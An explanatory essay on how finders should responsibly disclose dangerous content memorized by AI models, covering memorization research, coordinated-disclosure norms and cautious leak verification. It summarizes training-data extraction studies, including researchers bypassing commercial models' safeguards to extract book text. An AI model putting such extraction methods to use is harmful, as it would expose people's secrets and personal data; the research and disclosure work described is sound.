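# Responsible disclosure of dangerous content memorized by deployed AI models

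## What does it mean for a model to have memorized dangerous content?

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its developer trains it on an enormous body of writing, most of it from the public web. Some of that writing contains information nobody meant to share, such as passwords left in code, home addresses, and technical details that could help someone cause serious physical harm. Most of the training text can't be recovered from the model, but the model stores some passages well enough to reproduce them verbatim or nearly so. Researchers call this memorization, and it means that a stranger using the model may receive the passage. Responsible disclosure, a practice from software security, governs whom the person who notices such a leak (the finder) should tell, how fast, and when the public should hear of it.

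In a hypothetical case, a programmer is writing a script that uploads files to a cloud service. When she types the variable name for her access key and an equals sign, her coding assistant completes the line with forty characters in the right format. She takes them for a placeholder and forgets to replace them. The script runs, and the folders it lists belong to a company she has never heard of. Years earlier, an employee there had pasted the key into public code. Other programmers copied that code into their own projects, and the copies ended up in the assistant's training data.

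### How a passage gets into the weights

During training, a language model reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Its parameters, the billions of numbers also called its weights, are then adjusted so that the token that really came next gets a little more probability. The chance that the model will later produce a whole passage is the product of the chances of its tokens, so long passages are hard to reproduce verbatim. If each token has a 90% chance, a 50-token passage comes out intact about once in 200 tries. At 99%, it comes out intact about three times in five. Ordinary knowledge of English makes much of a proverb or a license notice predictable, but it doesn't help with a random access key, so a model that completes one correctly without outside help must have stored it.

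Models seldom memorize text that appears only once in their training data. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025), a survey, reports that models trained on raw data emitted about ten times as many memorized tokens as models trained on data without duplicates and near-duplicates. Doubling the number of copies of a text more than doubles memorization. *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* (2026) cites evidence that approximate copies can have the same effect as exact ones. The survey also reports that memorization rises log-linearly with model size, so each doubling of the parameter count adds a roughly constant amount.

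*Hubble* (2025) tested these factors in controlled experiments by planting sensitive texts in models' training data. A model with 8 billion parameters memorized more than a smaller one at the same number of copies, and it began to show memorization at fewer copies. Memorization was weaker when the planted texts were diluted in 500 billion tokens instead of 100 billion, and when they appeared early in training. In runs with a 1-billion-parameter model, memorization of texts planted only in the first quarter of training had faded by the end, while texts planted only in the last quarter were memorized more strongly than usual.

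What a model learns in training is not stored at a specific location. *LLMs Are Not Databases*, an issue brief from the International Center for Law & Economics, describes the parameters as encoding probabilities over sequences of tokens, with nothing that corresponds to a row in a table. (Lawyers disagree on whether such weights nonetheless hold personal data.) An administrator who finds a stray key in a database can delete its row, but the developer of the programmer's assistant cannot do the same, because the parameters that make the key a likely output also affect other outputs.

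### Discoverable and extractable memorization

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, set out side by side the two definitions that later work builds on. Write $\mathrm{Gen}(p)$ for the text a model produces from a prompt $p$, and suppose the training data contain a prefix $p$ followed directly by a passage $x$. Then $x$ is *discoverably memorized* if

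$$\mathrm{Gen}(p) = x,$$

that is, if the model, given the true beginning, continues with the true ending. The passage is *extractably memorized* if someone without access to the training data can construct any prompt $p$ for which $\mathrm{Gen}(p) = x$. The discoverable kind is mostly a developer's measure, since the test requires the data, and it serves as a rough ceiling. The extractable kind describes what an outsider can actually get, and a finder is nearly always an outsider.

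Before 2023, many models were known to discoverably memorize about 1% of their training data, but a well-known attack on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, had verifiably recovered only about 0.00001%. Nasr and colleagues traced most of this gap to the difficulty of verifying that outputs came from training data. They took nine open models with published training sets, prompted each with random five-token snippets of Wikipedia until it had produced a billion tokens, and searched the training data for matches. They found about 365,000 to 2.9 million distinct 50-token matches per model. Earlier attacks had worked fairly well, but the attackers had no way to confirm it. A finder's failure to prove that a string came from training data is therefore only weak evidence that it did not.

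*Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) gives 50 tokens, about 37 words, as the field's minimum length for a match to count as memorization. Nasr and colleagues had arrived at this figure by checking news articles written after their datasets closed, finding no accidental overlap longer than 25 tokens, and doubling that length. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) measured the error from shorter matches. It compared 5,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data of OLMo 2 32B, an open model, with 5,000 from entries dated after the model's training cutoff. The model reproduced 10-token continuations for 7.54% of the training passages and about 1.84% of the later ones, which it could not have memorized, so roughly a quarter of the apparent memorization was ordinary predictability.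 At 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%.

The same paper tightens the definition of "extractable". If each attempt yields a passage with probability $q$, then $n$ attempts yield it at least once with probability $1-(1-q)^n$. Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download), gives some book passages far more probability than comparable text from outside its training data, but still so little that nobody will ever see them. At $q = 10^{-21}$ and a thousand queries a second, producing one would take almost seven times the age of the universe. Cooper and colleagues therefore count a passage as extractable only if it scores above the baseline for comparable unseen text and a realistic number of queries is nearly certain to produce it. By their count, the model has memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, and 100,000 queries per passage are enough to extract 12.3%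 of the book verbatim. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) notes that repeated sampling can recover text that the model's single most likely answer misses, so one failure to reproduce a leak is weak evidence that the model can't leak the text.

The 50-token minimum is a rule for prose. It fits credentials badly, because many of these secrets that grant access to a system, such as passwords or the programmer's key, are shorter than 50 tokens. The rule is meant to exclude text that a model could predict without having memorized it, but forty random characters drawn from an alphabet of 64 allow $2^{240}$ possibilities, so a match with a real key cannot be luck. A phone number, however, has few digits and a familiar structure, so a model that makes one up may well produce somebody's real number.

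Commercial products add refusals and filters on top of the model, with uneven results. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tested four commercial models from 2025 and recovered 95.8% of the first Harry Potter novel from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. The Claude and GPT models complied only after the researchers bypassed their safeguards. Across the eleven copyrighted books in the study, most experiments recovered 10% or less. For training data in general, *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites estimates that models memorize between 0.1% and 10% of sequences. These figures concern novels, encyclopedia entries and ordinary web text, so they are not rates for passwords or addresses. A famous novel is close to the best case for memorization because it is so widely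 copied and quoted.

### Leaks with another cause

The programmer's forty-character key could have reached her screen without any memorization. Models learn the format of keys, and an invented string with the right opening and length looks real until someone tries it. An assistant that searches the web may have copied the key from a page that is still online, which would make the page the source of the leak. Or the key may have come from another customer's session or prompts through an ordinary service failure. *LLM Data Leakage*, an entry in the public security knowledge base MITRE D3FEND, groups leaks from training data, connected sources and other users' information under one heading, and they do look the same to the user. But each needs a different fix, and changing the model won't stop a leak between sessions.

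A model can also produce personal details by inference. King and Saade (2026) point out in *Data Privacy and Foundation Models* that a model may derive a fact about someone from demographics or from other people's data. ICLE gives the example of a model that calls John Doe a lawyer in Chicago because the name, the profession and the city are all common. The statement may even be true, although the training data contained no such passage for the model to memorize.

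The security company Dragos found leaks that could be mistaken for memorization. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) describes seeding two million AI prompts with canary tokens, fake secrets that raise an alarm when used. Each secret went out in only one request between July and November 2026, according to *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers*, a news report on the study by KBY Technologies. Attackers stole and used secrets from three companies that host models, in some cases within hours, and none of the three knew until Dragos told them. A model is unlikely to have memorized a string that occurred once and that thieves tried the same day, though someone who found such a secret and knew only that it had been in an AI prompt might suspect that a model had learned it. Some of the stolen secrets came from requests that the provider had rejected before any model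 ran. Dragos infers that the thieves were copying requests as they arrived.

King and Saade report that six major American developers use customers' chats for further training by default, so a secret that could be stolen from a prompt today could also be memorized by a future model.

### Who can make the item harmless

When memorization is the cause, the response depends largely on who can make the leaked item, the particular string or fact that the model emitted, harmless. If the item is a credential, the issuer, the service that created it, can revoke it, and it then gives no access even if the model keeps emitting it. Personal data have no issuer. The data subject, the living person whom the data concern, can change a phone number with some trouble but not a diagnosis or a date of birth, so protection depends mostly on stopping the output. Hazardous details, the technical information that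 could help cause serious physical harm, are worse still, because nobody can make them harmless once people know them. Every additional reader adds to the risk, including readers of a careless public write-up.

The vocabulary for reporting separates a weakness from its consequences. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a *flaw* as a set of conditions or behaviors that allow violations of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. Security professionals use *vulnerability* to mean a set of conditions that may lead to an incident. An *incident* is a real-world event that has resulted in harm, loss or a policy violation. In the invented case, the weakness that lets memorized strings out of the assistant is a flaw (an *extraction flaw*), and it is also a vulnerability because it may lead to a break-in. The script's entry into a stranger's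 account is a small incident. Revoking the key deals with the incident, but the flaw remains and might release other keys.

### The objection that the text was already public

Some writers doubt that memorized content deserves much alarm. They argue that models memorize mainly text that is repeated across the web, which is already public, so a model that emits it reveals little. ICLE adds that the people whose details come out tend to have a large public presence, as academics and journalists do, and that one-off facts about private individuals seldom appear. *Position: Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (2025) calls the threat of verbatim memorization overstated, especially for text that occurred fewer than four times in training. The skeptics have good evidence about the role of repetition, and a model probably does add little to the exposure when the original page is still online and easy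 to find.

But a model preserves the web as it stood when the developer collected it. The company in the invented case may have deleted its repository the next morning, but the copy in the weights remains. King and Saade stress that people have little or no way to correct or delete their data after a developer has used it, and that training brings back material that had been forgotten. Their example is MegaFace, a face-recognition dataset that drew on old Flickr photographs. The same applies to forgotten text. When reporters traced pictures of children in MegaFace to the people who had posted them, none of those people knew the pictures were in the dataset.

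A model can also combine personal details from separate sources. Someone's employer may be named on one site, their street on another and their pseudonym on a third. Each detail does little harm alone, and few people would take the trouble to connect them, but a model can return all three in one answer. Part of this is inference rather than memorization, though the distinction will hardly matter to the person described.

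A public page exposes a secret to people who find the page, but a model can expose one to someone who isn't looking for it, as with the programmer and the key. ICLE holds that random prompting produces little or no verbatim text, relying on the GPT-2 attack, which had 604 confirmed extractions in more than 600,000 outputs. But manual checking had kept that count low. When Nasr and colleagues could search the training data, they found that memorized strings made up between 0.16% and 1.44% of what their nine models produced from random snippets. Chat training, which those models lacked, makes such output rarer in ordinary use, although the same researchers got around it in ChatGPT in 2023.

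The objection is weakest for models that a company has fine-tuned, meaning trained further on its own documents, because those documents may never have been public. Fine-tuning also comes last, and King and Saade warn that models are more likely to memorize text that appears late in training. *Hubble* confirms this using planted texts.

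## What does software security already know about disclosure, and where does the comparison fail?

The programmer whose coding assistant gave her a stranger's access key has found a fault in someone else's product that could hurt people she has never met. People who find software bugs have been in that position for decades. The security field has debated what they owe the vendor (the company or project that makes the software) and everyone else, and has turned its answers into written rules with deadlines. Someone who finds memorized content can borrow much from those rules, but several depend on facts about software that don't hold for a trained model.

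### Secrecy, full disclosure and the compromise

Under the most cautious policy, the finder of a flaw tells only the vendor, who decides when, if ever, to tell the public. The argument for this secrecy is that attackers can't use a flaw they don't know about, so announcing it before it is fixed only exposes users. But a vendor under no pressure may be slow to fix it. Project Zero (2019), a Google team that searches for vulnerabilities in widely used software, recalls that its researchers left the timing to vendors for over a decade. Many fixes took more than six months, and some reported flaws were never fixed.

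Full disclosure means publishing all the details of a flaw at once. Its supporters reason that criminals may already know about the flaw, that defenders can't guard against something they haven't heard of, and that public embarrassment gets bugs fixed. Lent, Galinkin and colleagues (2025), in *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild*, add that defenders are busy with other work and benefit from someone else's analysis. But they also cite a finding by the security company Rapid7 that attackers used more than half of widely exploited vulnerabilities within a day of disclosure. That finding supports having a fix ready before disclosure at least as strongly as it supports full disclosure.

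Coordinated disclosure is a compromise in which the finder of a flaw privately tells those who can fix it, then publishes after a fix or an agreed period. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has handled such reports since 1988, according to its *CVD Guide*. In October 2000, CERT/CC (2000) announced on Bugtraq, a security mailing list, that it would now publish vulnerabilities 45 days after the first report, with or without a patch. Alan Paller of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, complained to Government Technology that this "plays into the hands of the bad guys", who don't need 45 days, but he granted that CERT/CC could hardly satisfy both camps.

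CERT/CC still has the 45-day disclosure rule and defends it in its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* against both objections to disclosure and calls for a shorter limit. It argues that without a responsible channel, finders who feel ignored publish anyway, often with a working exploit, to pressure the vendor. It also argues that a shorter limit wouldn't realistically help, because large organizations already struggle to meet 45 days. Project Zero uses "coordinated vulnerability disclosure" only for the older arrangement in which the vendor sets the date, but the term usually also covers disclosure with fixed deadlines.

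### The steps

A coordinated disclosure begins with a report to the vendor's security contact. The Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* lists what the kernel's developers need in a report: the exact versions affected, a description of the problem, the conditions under which it occurs, and a reproducer, meaning code or instructions that trigger it. The developers don't process reports that lack a version. Vendors commonly acknowledge a report within 24 to 48 hours, according to CERT/CC's *Choosing a Disclosure Policy*.

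The vendor's staff then triage the report by trying to reproduce the problem and deciding whether it is a security flaw and how urgent it is. Most reports to the Linux security team turn out to describe ordinary bugs. If the flaw is real, developers write and test a fix, and the finder often checks it. This check is useful because Project Zero has seen several first patches that were incomplete or introduced a new flaw.

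The vendor then drafts an advisory, a notice of which versions are affected and how to protect them. The flaw usually gets a CVE identifier, a catalog number that lets everyone refer to the same problem. The vendor publishes the advisory on the agreed date, and the finder often publishes a separate account.

When a vendor doesn't answer, the finder can publish after giving notice or ask a coordinator to step in. According to CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process*, the center first tries to verify the report and decides whether to take the case. It then contacts the vendor and plans to publish 45 days after its first attempt to reach them. One to two weeks before that date, it shows the draft to the finder and the vendor for comment, but it keeps the final say over what appears on its own site. On September 17, 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA launched VINCE-NT, an online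 platform for these cases that it hosts itself, to replace the one CERT/CC had hosted since 2020 (French, 2026, *New CISA-hosted VINCE-NT system revealed for coordinated vulnerability disclosure*).

Two international standards describe how software vendors should handle security flaws. ISO/IEC 29147 covers giving outsiders a way to report flaws, responding to them and issuing advisories. ISO/IEC 30111 covers verifying reports internally and developing and releasing fixes. Neither standard sets a universal deadline for publication, so the organizations that find flaws or coordinate their disclosure set the deadlines.

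### How long the vendor gets

By default, CERT/CC waits 45 days before publishing a flaw. It shortens this period if the flaw is being actively exploited or poses an especially serious threat, and lengthens it if the repair requires changing a technical standard or a core part of an operating system. It warns vendors before it publishes.

Project Zero long gave vendors more time and made fewer exceptions. Under its *90+30 policy*, which ran from 2021 until November 2026, a vendor had 90 days to ship a patch. Project Zero then waited 30 days after the patch to publish the details, so that users could install it. A patch on day 47, for example, meant publication on day 77. If the vendor missed the deadline, Project Zero published on day 90 unless the vendor could deliver a patch within another 14 days. For a flaw that attackers were already using, the vendor had 7 days, plus a possible 3-day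 grace period. Google's researchers had justified the 7-day limit in a statement by pointing out that attackers compromise more computers each day the flaw stays undisclosed (Dark Reading, *Google Sets New 'Aggressive' 7-Day Deadline For Vendors*).

In July 2025 the team began announcing its reports within about a week of filing them. Each notice names the vendor, the product, the filing date and the deadline, but gives no technical details (Willis, 2025). Willis wanted to alert companies that build products on the affected component, since they often learn late that a fix exists.

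On November 13, 2026, Project Zero dropped the extra 30 days. *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026) sets out the new rule, under which details become public 90 days after the report whether or not the vendor has patched the flaw. The limit falls to 60 days on February 2, 2027, and to 30 days on January 3, 2028. For now, the change can shorten or lengthen the wait. A patch on day 83 no longer delays publication past day 90, but after a patch on day 47 the details stay private until day 90 unless the vendor asks for earlier publication. Silvanovich explains that language models now help attackers find flaws and work out from a patch, almost immediately, what it repaired. Her team also finds several vulnerabilities a week in products where it once found a few a year, and can't negotiate over each one.

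Three days later the AI developer Anthropic, which uses its models to look for bugs in other people's software, shortened its deadlines too. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the deadline from 90 days to 30 for high- and critical-severity flaws and to 45 for the rest, starting with reports made on January 1, 2027. The 7-day limit for flaws that attackers are already exploiting stays. If a fix requires changing a technical specification, or the software is hard to update, Anthropic will agree on a separate timetable with the vendor. These deadlines apply to flaws Anthropic reports to others, so a finder can't infer from them how quickly Anthropic would act on a leak from its own model.

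### Whether deadlines speed up repairs

Project Zero's records suggest that disclosure deadlines get vendors to fix bugs faster. From February 2015 to July 2025, the team counted 1,927 issues, closed or still open. Vendors fixed 1,629 of them, about 85%, within 90 days and another 238 within the grace period. The remaining 60 became public without a patch. One vendor became 40% faster at responding to bugs in the same product over seven years, and another doubled the regularity of its security updates.

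These figures compare well with the six-month waits of the previous decade, but there is no control group, and vendors may have been getting faster anyway. Project Zero also acknowledges that some vendors prioritize its reports over those without deadlines, so part of the gain may have come from delaying fixes for bugs that others reported. Vendors raised the same worry when the team consulted them about its 2026 rule. They added that a deadline too short to meet might lead some companies to stop trying.

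Anyone who sets disclosure deadlines also has to justify publishing when the deadline passes and no fix exists. Project Zero maintains that publishing a few unfixed bugs has no net short-term effect on what attackers can do. It argues that each report usually describes only one of several flaws an attack would need, and that an attacker skilled enough to exploit the others could have found another way in. This is plausible for the kind of bug the team reports. Someone who finds memorized content can't rely on the same argument, because an attacker can use a working password as is.

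### When many parties need the fix

One flaw may affect dozens of products. The fix for a bug in a chip's driver, for instance, reaches users only after the phone maker builds it into its own update. Willis calls the delay between the two companies the "upstream patch gap". The coordinator has to decide who learns of the flaw early. CERT/CC generally tells anyone it trusts who can contribute to a solution, often including vendors whose products turn out to be safe. By default, Project Zero does not share its reports with third parties. It has found that sharing under an embargo, an agreement to stay silent until a set date, raises the risk of leaks and slows patches, and that the parties apply inconsistent criteria for whom to include.

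Security groups can disagree even about when an embargo starts. The Linux security team allows a delay of up to 7 days, or exceptionally 14, counted from when a fix is ready. Linux distributions, which coordinate through a mailing list, count from the first message to the list, whether or not a fix exists, so the security team tells finders not to contact that list until the maintainers have accepted a fix. Project Zero allowed a much longer delay, 216 days, for Spectre and Meltdown, a family of processor flaws. That was one of ten extensions in 2,103 cases.

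In practice, an embargo also ends when somebody else finds the flaw or when the first party ships its fix, because attackers can then compare the old code with the new. AI has made independent discovery much more common. Linux developers now require anyone who found a bug with AI help to treat it as public, because several researchers tend to find such bugs at once, often on the same day. They still ask the finder not to post the code that reproduces it. Stanley (2026), a vulnerability coordinator for large open-source projects, is tempted in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* to give up embargoes for AI-found flaws altogether. Coopersmith (2026), in a reply with the same title, lists maintainers of internet name servers who seem to agree. Fox (2026), writing for the software company Red Hat in *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse*, argues that the speed of AI is no reason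 to abandon a process that depends on human trust.

Stanley also worries that if a maintainer asks a chatbot for help with an embargoed flaw, and the chatbot's developer trains on users' chats, the next model could memorize the flaw. A finder who pastes a leaked key into a chatbot for help with the report runs the same risk.

The same memorized content can appear in many vendors' products, either because the products run on the same model or because several developers trained different models on the same web page. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* quotes Lauren McIlvenny, who advised on the new AI reporting platform FLARE-AI. She observes that a person who spots a problem in one model isn't looking across all the other vendors that may share it. This matters less for a leaked key, because revoking it once protects against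 every model that has memorized it. A home address can't be revoked, so each developer would have to act separately.

### Six assumptions behind the software rules

The Software Engineering Institute, CERT/CC's parent organization, has been moving toward treating AI flaws like other vulnerabilities. Its *On Managing Vulnerabilities in AI/ML Systems* (2021) asked, as a thought experiment, what would happen if flaws in machine learning received CVE identifiers. McIlvenny now describes issuing them as part of the service. Researchers have been slower to adopt the procedure. Lent and colleagues surveyed 80 peer-reviewed papers on the security of language technology and found that responsible disclosure was not widespread. *Coordinated Disclosure for AI: Beyond Security Vulnerabilities* (2024) argued that flaws in learned systems raise difficulties of their own. For memorized content, those difficulties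 concern six things that a software vendor and a finder can usually take for granted.

| Assumption | Credential | Personal data | Hazardous details |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vendor can fix it | The issuer can, by revoking it | The developer can limit output | The developer can limit output |
| The fix removes the problem | Yes, for that credential | Seldom; the data may stay in the weights | Seldom; the details may stay in the weights |
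| The flaw is separate from the harm | Yes, once revoked | Only if the report omits the data | Only if the report omits the details |
| The victim is the vendor's customer | Usually the issuer's customer | Often not | No; it could be anyone |
| The behavior is reproducible | As a frequency | As a frequency | As a frequency |
| Copies can be updated | Unnecessary after revocation | On the developer's servers only | On the developer's servers only |

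Finders report software flaws to the vendor because the vendor controls the code. The programmer's key is most usefully reported to its issuer, which can revoke it but may have had no part in building the model. Revocation improves on an ordinary patch because it takes effect everywhere and users don't have to install anything. For personal data and hazardous details, the finder can only turn to the developer or to the deployer that runs the product, and neither can simply cut a passage out of the weights. Either can add an output filter, a check outside the model that blocks certain text, or the developer can try unlearning, which adjusts the model to behave as if it had never seen the passage. CERT/CC's policy allows extra time for slow repairs, but a longer deadline helps only if a repair eventually comes.

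People in software also disagree about what counts as fixed. Silvanovich notes that vendors increasingly respond by temporarily disabling the affected code, and Project Zero no longer bases its publication date on whether a bug counts as fixed. An output filter is a similar measure. It may protect users well for a time, but the passage is still in the model, and a differently worded request or a change to the product may cause the model to output it again.

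The third assumption, that one can describe a flaw without doing the damage, matters most for publication. A bug report only explains how an attack might work, but a report that contains hazardous details or somebody's diagnosis has already exposed them. When a vendor refuses to fix a bug, Project Zero publishes the technical details, which puts pressure on the vendor. Copying this practice would be dangerous, because publishing a leaked diagnosis when a developer refuses to act would harm the patient.

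A finder can avoid much of this by reporting the extraction flaw separately from the leaked item. A harmless passage, such as a software license, may be enough to show that the model outputs memorized text. The finder can also follow the Linux practice of mentioning that a reproducer exists and sending it only to maintainers who ask. The extraction method stays sensitive as long as it works, because others could use it to extract other people's secrets. In that respect the flaw is much like an ordinary vulnerability, and the software rules suit it far better than they suit the leaked item.

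Software advisories work because the people at risk use the product and can update it. A person whose phone number a chatbot reveals may never have used one. She won't read the vendor's advisory, and she would have no update to install. A flaw in a hospital's software can also expose patients who never chose that software, but the hospital is the vendor's customer and has duties toward its patients. There may be no such intermediary between a model's developer and a stranger whose information is in the training data. Disclosure is harder still when a model has memorized hazardous details, because nobody can say in advance who the victim would be.

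All three kinds of content can be hard to reproduce. Linux developers hold that an issue nobody can reproduce isn't exploitable and so isn't a security bug. But a language model usually picks its words partly at random. Suppose a prompt brings out a key once in a thousand attempts on average. An employee who tries it ten times has about a 1% chance of seeing the key and will most likely close the report, while an attacker who tries it ten thousand times has a more than 99.99% chance of getting the key. Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, therefore recommend that reports include statistics on how often the unwanted output appears. Repairs are hard to test for the same reason. If the output still appeared in 0.3% of attempts, a test of 1,000 attempts would miss it about one time in twenty. Software has intermittent bugs too, often ones that depend on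 timing, but its developers can usually inspect the code to see why a bug appears. Someone who finds a software bug can also name the exact version of the program, which a chatbot's user often can't do.

The last assumption holds better for a model that runs only on its developer's servers than for most software, because the developer changes the model once and every user gets the change without installing anything. It is weakest for open-weight models, because people who have downloaded the weights can keep the old version for good and may have built new models from it. The closest software parallel is a case that Lent and colleagues take from the ethics literature, in which researchers find a flaw in a medical implant whose manufacturer has gone out of business. Publishing the flaw would inform the patients, who could do little about it, and might also help an attacker. Lent and colleagues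 explain that, in practice, a finder with no vendor to turn to may tell only an emergency response team like CERT/CC or a trusted group of specialists. Someone who finds hazardous details in an open-weight model can do the same, even though its developer is still in business and reachable.

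## How can a finder confirm a leak without causing harm?

The programmer learned that her key was real by accident, when her script listed another company's folders. Most finders have only a string that the model may have made up. Reporting an invented key wastes the recipient's time, but carelessly checking a real one can spread the secret or break the law. It makes sense to start with the least intrusive check and stop as soon as the evidence is good enough to act on.

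### Four checks on a suspected key

The finder can first check whether the string's opening characters, length and alphabet match the issuer's format. A string that doesn't match is almost certainly invented or garbled, but one that does may be invented too. GitGuardian, a company that scans code for leaked secrets, summarizes a 2024 study in which Huang and colleagues collected 8,127 suggestions from the coding assistant GitHub Copilot. Of these, 2,702 passed the format filters, which check only whether a string looks like a key.

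On the open web, a string's format can be a much worse guide to whether it is a working credential. In *Keys on Doormats*, Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) searched about 10 million websites and found some 2 million strings that matched the credential formats of 14 services. Only 1,748 of them worked, about one in 1,100. The share that worked depended heavily on how distinctive the format was. 85% of the apparent Telegram tokens worked, but only 119 of the 1.9 million apparent GitHub tokens did, because the scanner's pattern for GitHub also matched tracking IDs and file fingerprints.

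A search of public code can show that the string existed before the model produced it. The string might still be a dummy value from a manual, so Nie, Xu and colleagues (2024) excluded matches that were only usage examples in *Decoding Secret Memorization in Code LLMs Through Token-Level Characterization*. The assistant may also have just fetched the string from the web, so the finder should turn off web search and try again in a new session. Finding no match in public code proves little, since the owner may have deleted the page years ago.

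Searching for the whole key reveals it to the search company. Searching for a fragment is enough, because even a dozen random characters are very unlikely to match by chance. Demir and colleagues used only the first 15 characters of each key to trace it through old copies of the web.

The issuer can check its own records and say whether the key is live, without anyone logging in, and can revoke the key at the same time. Its answer won't show that the model memorized the key, and it may refuse to discuss a customer's account with a stranger. Some issuers have automated this check. Leon, in *How TruffleHog Verifies Secrets*, praises the networking company Tailscale for running an address used only to check leaked secrets, which returns as little data as possible.

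The last check is to try the key, usually with a request that changes nothing. For Amazon's cloud, Demir and colleagues used a call that returns only the account's identifier, and they checked only the status code. Success proves that the key is real and active at that moment. A failed request is harder to interpret. Leon points out that one service returns "too many requests" for a valid key whose owner has reached a usage limit, and that a server error doesn't show whether the key works. A request can also fail because the model memorized a real key that its owner revoked long ago.

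### The dispute over trying the key

Secret-scanning companies test whether keys work because checking only their format overwhelmed customers. Leon, who works for Truffle Security, recalls that in 2019 scanners flagged anything that looked like a secret, leaving security teams with a huge number of false positives. Truffle Security makes the scanner TruffleHog and also tested the keys it found in a web archive used for AI training. Demir and colleagues likewise wrote only to the owners of keys they had confirmed, because otherwise they would have had to send 2 million warnings, nearly all of them false.

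Researchers who study memorization differ on whether to test the credentials that models produce. Nie and colleagues tried the keys from their model and used code search when a live request was inconclusive. Huang and colleagues tried only credentials that weren't sensitive, such as test keys for the payment service Stripe, and found two that worked. Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Secrets Extraction against Black-box LLMs*, sent no live requests, for "academic-ethics reasons", and relied on matches in public code.

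Such restraint matters because the owner of the key hasn't agreed to the test, which may set off an alarm and send staff looking for an intruder. Even a mild request can return private information. Leon's own example, which checks a key for the service Doppler, returns basic profile information about the account holder. A finder may also be tempted to go further. Demir and colleagues say that they never used a key to reach privileged information, but they also worked out that the 119 GitHub tokens gave access to 9,720 repositories, 4,270 of them private. That inventory showed how much damage one token could do, but compiling it required more than a status code.

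The law is the other reason. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) makes it a crime to access a computer without authorization, and having a working key does not count as authorization. Under the Department of Justice's *9-48.000*, a charging policy last updated in May 2022, federal prosecutors should decline a case if the evidence shows that the finder was doing good-faith security research. To qualify, the finder must have accessed the computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm. The results must also be used mainly to make that class of machines or services, or their users, safer.

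A leaked key fits this definition awkwardly because the flaw is in the AI model, but the computer that the finder would enter belongs to a cloud provider, and the account belongs to one of its customers. Under the policy's commentary, prosecutors may still charge someone for entering another person's account, but they have to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorized. The programmer's first run of her script would probably not meet that standard, because she thought the key was a placeholder. A second run to check whether the key still worked would be much harder to defend.

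The policy guides government lawyers and gives nobody a right to rely on it in court. It also doesn't affect civil claims under the CFAA, according to a legal analysis on Mondaq, and a company that has spent $5,000 dealing with a vulnerability may have grounds to sue. Researchers outside the United States have to consider the CFAA as well as their own computer-misuse laws. The Cyberlaw Clinic at Harvard Law School (2024) warns that the CFAA has a seemingly worldwide scope and can cause trouble for people abroad, although it isn't directly enforceable there.

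Much of this disagreement comes from differences in scale. A company with 2 million candidates needs some way to discard the false ones, but somebody with a single suspicious string can send it to the issuer. The issuer will give a more reliable answer than a login attempt would and can act on it immediately. If the key turns out to be invented, the finder has only sent an unnecessary message. An individual finder therefore has little reason to try the key, unless its owner agrees or the issuer offers a checking service open to outsiders.

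The finder also doesn't need to learn what the key gives access to. A firmware developer told Demir and colleagues that an exposed token could only read public files, then checked and admitted that it had full access. He could check this lawfully.

### When the leak is about a person

An address or phone number has no issuer that a finder can ask to confirm it. Calling the number is like testing a leaked key by using it, and may frighten the person who answers. A finder can search for a public page that lists the same name and detail together, but the search also reveals them to the search company. It is safest for finders to test with their own details, or with those of someone who has agreed to it.

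Collecting more examples to prove a leak also creates a legal problem. The GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, places most duties on the *controller*, whoever decides why and how to process personal data. Processing covers almost anything done with the data, including collecting, storing, retrieving, disclosing and erasing it. *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (Nolte, Finck and Meding, 2025) explains that the controller is usually an organization, but that academics who choose their own data and methods may be controllers themselves. A researcher who gets a model to emit a thousand home addresses and saves them may therefore become responsible for a new collection of personal data, whatever duties the model's developer has.

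The addresses are still personal data even if they were once public or the model got some of them slightly wrong. Nolte and colleagues add that the GDPR can apply to researchers outside the EU who process the data of people inside it. Regulators have fined individual researchers, and have fined universities at least 35 times. An ordinary user who sees one stranger's number and closes the window faces much less legal risk, since the GDPR exempts purely personal activity.

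A controller needs a legal basis, such as consent or a legitimate interest, and has to keep the data secure. Researchers must also practice data minimization, processing no more data than their purpose requires. EU countries may relax some of the data subjects' rights for scientific research, but lawyers disagree about the extent of these exemptions, so a finder shouldn't rely on them.

The finder should stop after the first few examples and record how many there were and of what kind, with the names and numbers masked. If the developer needs an original to reproduce the problem, the finder can keep one encrypted copy, limit access to named people and delete it on a date set in advance. Until then, the person concerned may ask to see the data or have it erased. The finder can often demonstrate a leak without using private people's data. Nolte and colleagues had a model complete the name of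 the US president to show that it stored personal data. They chose the president to avoid exposing anyone less well known.

### Abuse material and hazardous details

A finder should not gather proof of child sexual abuse material. Longpre and colleagues warn that possessing or submitting such evidence may be illegal, even if the images are synthetic. They class these as strict-liability cases, in which a person can commit the offense without bad intent. The risk is greatest with image generators, some of which were trained on LAION-5B, a public dataset in which researchers found such material.

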